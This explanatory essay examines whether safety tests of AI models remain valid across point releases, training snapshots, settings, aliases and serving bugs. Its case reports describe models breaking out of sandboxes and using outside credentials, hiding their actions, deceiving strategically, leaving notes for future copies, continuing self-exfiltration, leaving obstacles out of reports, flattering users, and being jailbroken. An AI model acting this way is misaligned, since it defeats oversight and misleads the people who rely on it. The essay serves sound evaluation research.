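Some of the largest changes between recent versions have been in how the models tend to behave. Anthropic put its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour may have improved less in real use than in the test.

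Applying the Mythos 5 result to Mythos 5.2 would have overestimated this behaviour about thirteenfold. That error would have been on the safe side, but a new version is not guaranteed to show less of the behaviour than the one before it.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were more mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden this problem. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so a customer who relies on the model's reports but uses it without those instructions would have a reason to repeat those two tests.

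New evidence can also change the risk assessment of unmodified models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a group of risks that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes this to recent cybersecurity incidents, including attacks that three of the company's models carried out during internal tests. Anthropic was already heavily using a more capable successor to Mythos 5, but it described that model as a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview.

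The same assessment uses evidence about some models to support claims about others. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and the successor, Model 2, and covers the remaining models in about a page. One of its four arguments against severe hidden misalignment is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely in the current ones. The other three concern training experiments, the models' own training and a direct alignment assessment. Experience with earlier models is reasonable supporting evidence but would be weak on its own because, as the report acknowledges, capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

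### The price of testing everything again

A full assessment for every release would take up much of the time between releases. If each one took the EU Code's 20 business days, or four weeks, Anthropic would have spent more than a third of the time between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 reassessing. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that the tests would also have been worse.

Much of that cost comes from work with people, such as trials that measure how much a model helps novices, or weeks of probing by specialists. Automated tests are expensive to design, but running an existing one on another version is comparatively cheap, and a few runs can reveal a large change. In 20 sandbox scenarios, a model that went outside its limits at Mythos 5's rate would have done so about eight times, while one with Mythos 5.2's rate would usually have done so once or not at all.

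Small shifts in dangerous capability are much harder to detect with automated tests, as the biology scores for Opus 4.1 showed. Developers should therefore consider how close the original model was to the threshold when deciding which expensive tests to repeat. Anthropic followed a similar principle in 2023 by allowing harder tests to wait until easier ones showed warning signs.

The cases here show that a modest gain in capability is a poor reason to skip tests of refusals and propensities. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both changed in ways that a test of hacking or biology would have missed. The cases cannot show how often a point release changes a model's risk, because developers chose most of the tests and which results to publish, and the releases that attracted attention may be unusual.

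Developers may accept longer delays for larger jumps in capability. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is enough time to rerun automated tests and follow up a surprising result, but it is half the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code.

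## Whether the tested snapshot is the released one

Even a developer that runs a full assessment for a new release may do much of the testing on a version it never releases, because some tests take weeks and post-training often continues until shortly before release.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 June and expects to have the final version on 22 May. A trial with human participants takes four weeks, so it has to start in early May with the best checkpoint available then. Automated tests take two days and can wait for the final version. On release day, the developer has automated test results for the model it is releasing, but the trial results are for a checkpoint almost three weeks older. To run the trial on the final version, the developer would have to postpone the release and keep the weights unchanged until then.

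Outside evaluators often have even less time. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model, according to METR's report as preserved by Longterm Wiki. In 2026, METR and the research organisation Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release under severe time limits, according to Section 2 of an online summary of the model's system card.

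A developer's employees may start using a model well before the final version exists. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another part of that summary, notes that Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. The summary's *Overview* adds that earlier versions had escaped from sandboxes, collected credentials and covered up what they had done, and that the final version did these things much less. The final version's results are therefore poor evidence about the risks of using earlier versions inside the company. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use.

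### What each way of testing supports

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it tested snapshots from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse. It also tested the final release candidates, and it generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot.

If a model's hacking score rises from 30% to 34% and then 39% across successive snapshots, and training continues for two more weeks, a reader can expect the final version to score at least 39%. Trends predict propensities less reliably than capabilities, because a developer that finds bad behaviour will usually train against it.

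Some of Anthropic's snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. The company compiled the scores of all the snapshots in the internal report that informed its choice of safeguards, and described this as a conservative approach. A developer with such a report can judge the model by the highest score on each test. This is cautious, partly because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If six snapshots all have a true score of 60% and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured score will average about 64%. When even the highest scores are below a threshold, the released version is probably below it too.

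The same figure would misrepresent the released model. If the next model's final version scored 62%, it would look weaker than its predecessor despite being slightly better. Anthropic avoided this problem in the public system card by reporting results for the final version unless it stated otherwise. Taking the worst result from any snapshot also makes little sense for propensities, because it would attribute behaviour to the final model that the developer had already trained away.

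Tests of helpful-only versions measure capability but not whether the refusals work. The refusals may also not be fully removed. In one influenza test, about 2% of transcripts from the helpful-only version of Opus 4 contained plans to withhold details, so its score may have slightly understated its ability. OpenAI similarly ran its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards, so users should see fewer harmful answers than those tests suggest, provided the safeguards work.

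In one of Anthropic's trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Anthropic thought this snapshot was probably less capable than the final version. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, which corresponds to a score of 70%. The final version would have had to raise the score by 28 points to reach that limit, so relying on the older result was reasonable. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 7 points below the limit, and that gap would have been too small to rely on an earlier snapshot in the same way.

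Sometimes the tested and released versions have the same weights but different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is GPT-5.5 running extra computation in parallel as it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and reports separate tests of Pro where the setting might materially change the risk. Relying on the ordinary version's results seems more reasonable for refusals than for hacking, where many parallel attempts could solve a problem that one attempt would not.

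### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo Research

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The snapshot also tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

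Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through such scheming. It was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were. But because it deceived so often when deception was useful, Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it publicly or internally.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It blamed most of Apollo's findings on a severe problem in the early snapshots, which would follow almost any instruction in an operator's system prompt, however harmful. In simulations, they bought fentanyl and stolen identities and gave advice on attacking infrastructure. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests and never used a typical prompt for a helpful and harmless assistant. Some tests also contained obviously artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.". Anthropic therefore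 doubted that the absolute rates meant much, but it called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

While looking for the cause, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission fully explained the problem, and fixing it took several other changes to the alignment training.

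Anthropic then repeated its own tests. One set of system prompts told the model to run deceptive services, such as a medical advice app that promoted sham products. The early snapshots had complied in almost every case, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. It still followed other harmful system prompts on rare occasions, usually when the tester had also written a long opening for its answer. Because its automated audits included scenarios similar to Apollo's, Anthropic believed the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models in Apollo's tests. Nobody ran those tests on the final version.

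A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* liked the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back. The criticism is fair. Rerunning the same tests would have given the most direct evidence of whether the fixes worked, and Apollo would have had no stake in the answer. Still, Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot that Anthropic did not release, and finding serious problems while there is time to fix them is a good reason to test early. Apollo neither advised against releasing the final Opus 4 nor cleared it.

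Anthropic caught another problem too late. In simulations where Opus 4 believed it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training had not substantially penalised this behaviour, and Anthropic added targeted training only near the end, so the final model still largely behaved this way. Anthropic released it because the model rarely started such attempts and the company believed its security could stop them.

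### GPT-5.5 and its final safeguards

GPT-5.5's safeguards were unfinished when AISI tested the model in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different requests. With this jailbreak, the model gave prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

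OpenAI then updated the safeguards. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

AISI's result thus showed that an earlier set of safeguards had failed, and the evidence for the final set came from OpenAI. Blocking jailbreaks that testers have already found is also easier than withstanding another six hours of work by the same experts. Transformer argues that the public should not have to rely on OpenAI's word for a model this capable. It accepts that the new safeguards may be robust and that monitoring and account bans provide further protection.

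The change in safeguards would not have affected AISI's findings about capability as long as the weights stayed the same. AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It cautioned that such results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model, and that the simulated networks had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts.

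### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A released model can also move away from the tested one through updates. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. It began rolling out one of them on Thursday 24 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

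OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their relative weights determine which answers the model learns to prefer. The update included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

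A simple example shows how a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose training scores each answer as

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

An honest answer gets a main reward of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the user rating has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores higher at w = 0.2 (0.72 to 0.66), but the flattering answer scores higher at w = 0.4 (0.72 to 0.64). Above w ≈ 0.29, every training step on such a pair favours flattery.

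The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks, including those on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please people would have passed this test whether or not its answers were good for them.

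The one warning came from expert testers, some of whom reported after talking to the model that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

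OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the trial with users looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected users to notice little difference.

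These rules address the failure better than a capability-based trigger would, because the update could make GPT-4o worse without making it more capable. They still rely on testers noticing a problem and on managers taking the testers seriously.

OpenAI has also developed a way to compare model versions on realistic conversations before release. For GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used automated labels to estimate how often the new answers would break OpenAI's rules. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the rules on harassment. OpenAI calls the method experimental. When GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrote its own answers, the rates differed from those in the original conversations, so the method itself may cause part of any difference it shows between two models.

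### Dated names and moving names

Companies that build products on a model through its developer's programming interface (API) can often choose between two kinds of name. A dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refers to one fixed snapshot. A short name, such as "gpt-4o", is an alias that the developer can redirect to a newer snapshot. In 2024, this alias pointed first to a May snapshot and later to the August one.

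Suppose a clinic tests an assistant under the short name in March and finds that it handles questions about overdoses well. In June, the developer points that name to a newer version. The clinic's software still uses the same name, but the March results now describe a model it no longer uses. Using the dated name would have prevented this until the developer retired the snapshot, but the clinic would also have missed any safety improvements in the newer version. Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot choose a dated snapshot.

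People have been concerned about such changes since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that a service's behaviour could change substantially within a few months while its name stayed the same.

### Changed output from unchanged weights

A model's behavior can change even when its snapshot is fixed. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that thousands of identical servers were loading the same model file with the same software, and that the company saw nowhere "where drift could happen", according to a post reproduced by Willison (2024). Anthropic found several such places the following year.

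In McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company described three faults that had affected Claude in August and early September:

- The system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
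- An error in the software that prepares programs for those chips sometimes removed the likeliest next token from consideration.

The last fault came partly from a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the software used 32 bits for some operations. For example, token probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3015 round to the same number in the 16-bit format, but at 32 bits the second is higher. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens as most likely. When engineers removed an older workaround, they exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens.

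Dropping the most likely token could make a model less safe. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with the first word of a refusal 97% of the time, with "Sure" 2% of the time and with something else 1% of the time. If the software drops the most likely token, "Sure" becomes the first word of two thirds of answers. Anthropic did not report that Claude lost refusals in this way, but such a fault could mean that results from refusal tests no longer apply, even though the weights are unchanged.

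The faults also affected customers unevenly. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. Customers could therefore get different output under the same model name, depending on where they bought access and which chips handled the request.

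Anthropic's usual benchmarks and safety tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited how much engineers could examine users' conversations. The company then developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. Such tests can find a faulty component directly, whereas a benchmark reveals a fault only if it occurs often enough to lower the score.

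Product settings caused a similar episode in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding tool to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt had told the model to keep its messages short. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but in a broader set of tests run later, it lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one test.

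None of the changes affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic was slow to notice partly because many of its employees had been using different builds of the tool from the public one. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

### Matching a result to a release

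A model's name often does not show which release a test result applies to. GPT-4o had several versions under one name, while Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners, does not. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. Results from that service would therefore not apply to a customer who used the model without those instructions.

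A useful record therefore identifies the version, its date, its numerical precision and its safeguards, and describes any training that came after the test. The following hypothetical record compares a version that outside evaluators tested with the one that the developer released:

| Entry | Tested version | Released version | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Checkpoint 14 | Snapshot dated 20 November | The weights differ, so every result needs a reason to carry over |
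| Date | 3 November | 20 November | The developer had 17 days to make changes |
| Precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | Capability results probably hold, but refusals need checking |
| Safeguards | No trained refusals and no filter | Trained refusals and a filter | The tests provide no evidence that the safeguards work |
| Later training | Not applicable | Another round of reinforcement learning on coding | The hacking score may now be too low, and propensities may have changed |

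If people use the model through a particular product, the record should also include the system prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning and the platform. A developer could identify the weights more reliably by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one weight does. Anyone who downloads an open model can check the hash, but for a closed model only an evaluator with access to the file could check it. The hash also would not show how much the weights had changed.

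Readers need the same information when developers compare a new model with older ones. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. It also recalculated older scores on a health benchmark after changing how it ran the test and adjusting for the length of answers. A reader who takes one model's score from its launch card and another's from a later card may therefore be comparing results from different versions, different test methods or both.

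The entry on later training is the hardest for outsiders to fill in. Without it, a reader of the hypothetical record could see that 17 days had passed, but not whether the developer had spent them completing paperwork or training the model further in ways that improved its hacking ability.
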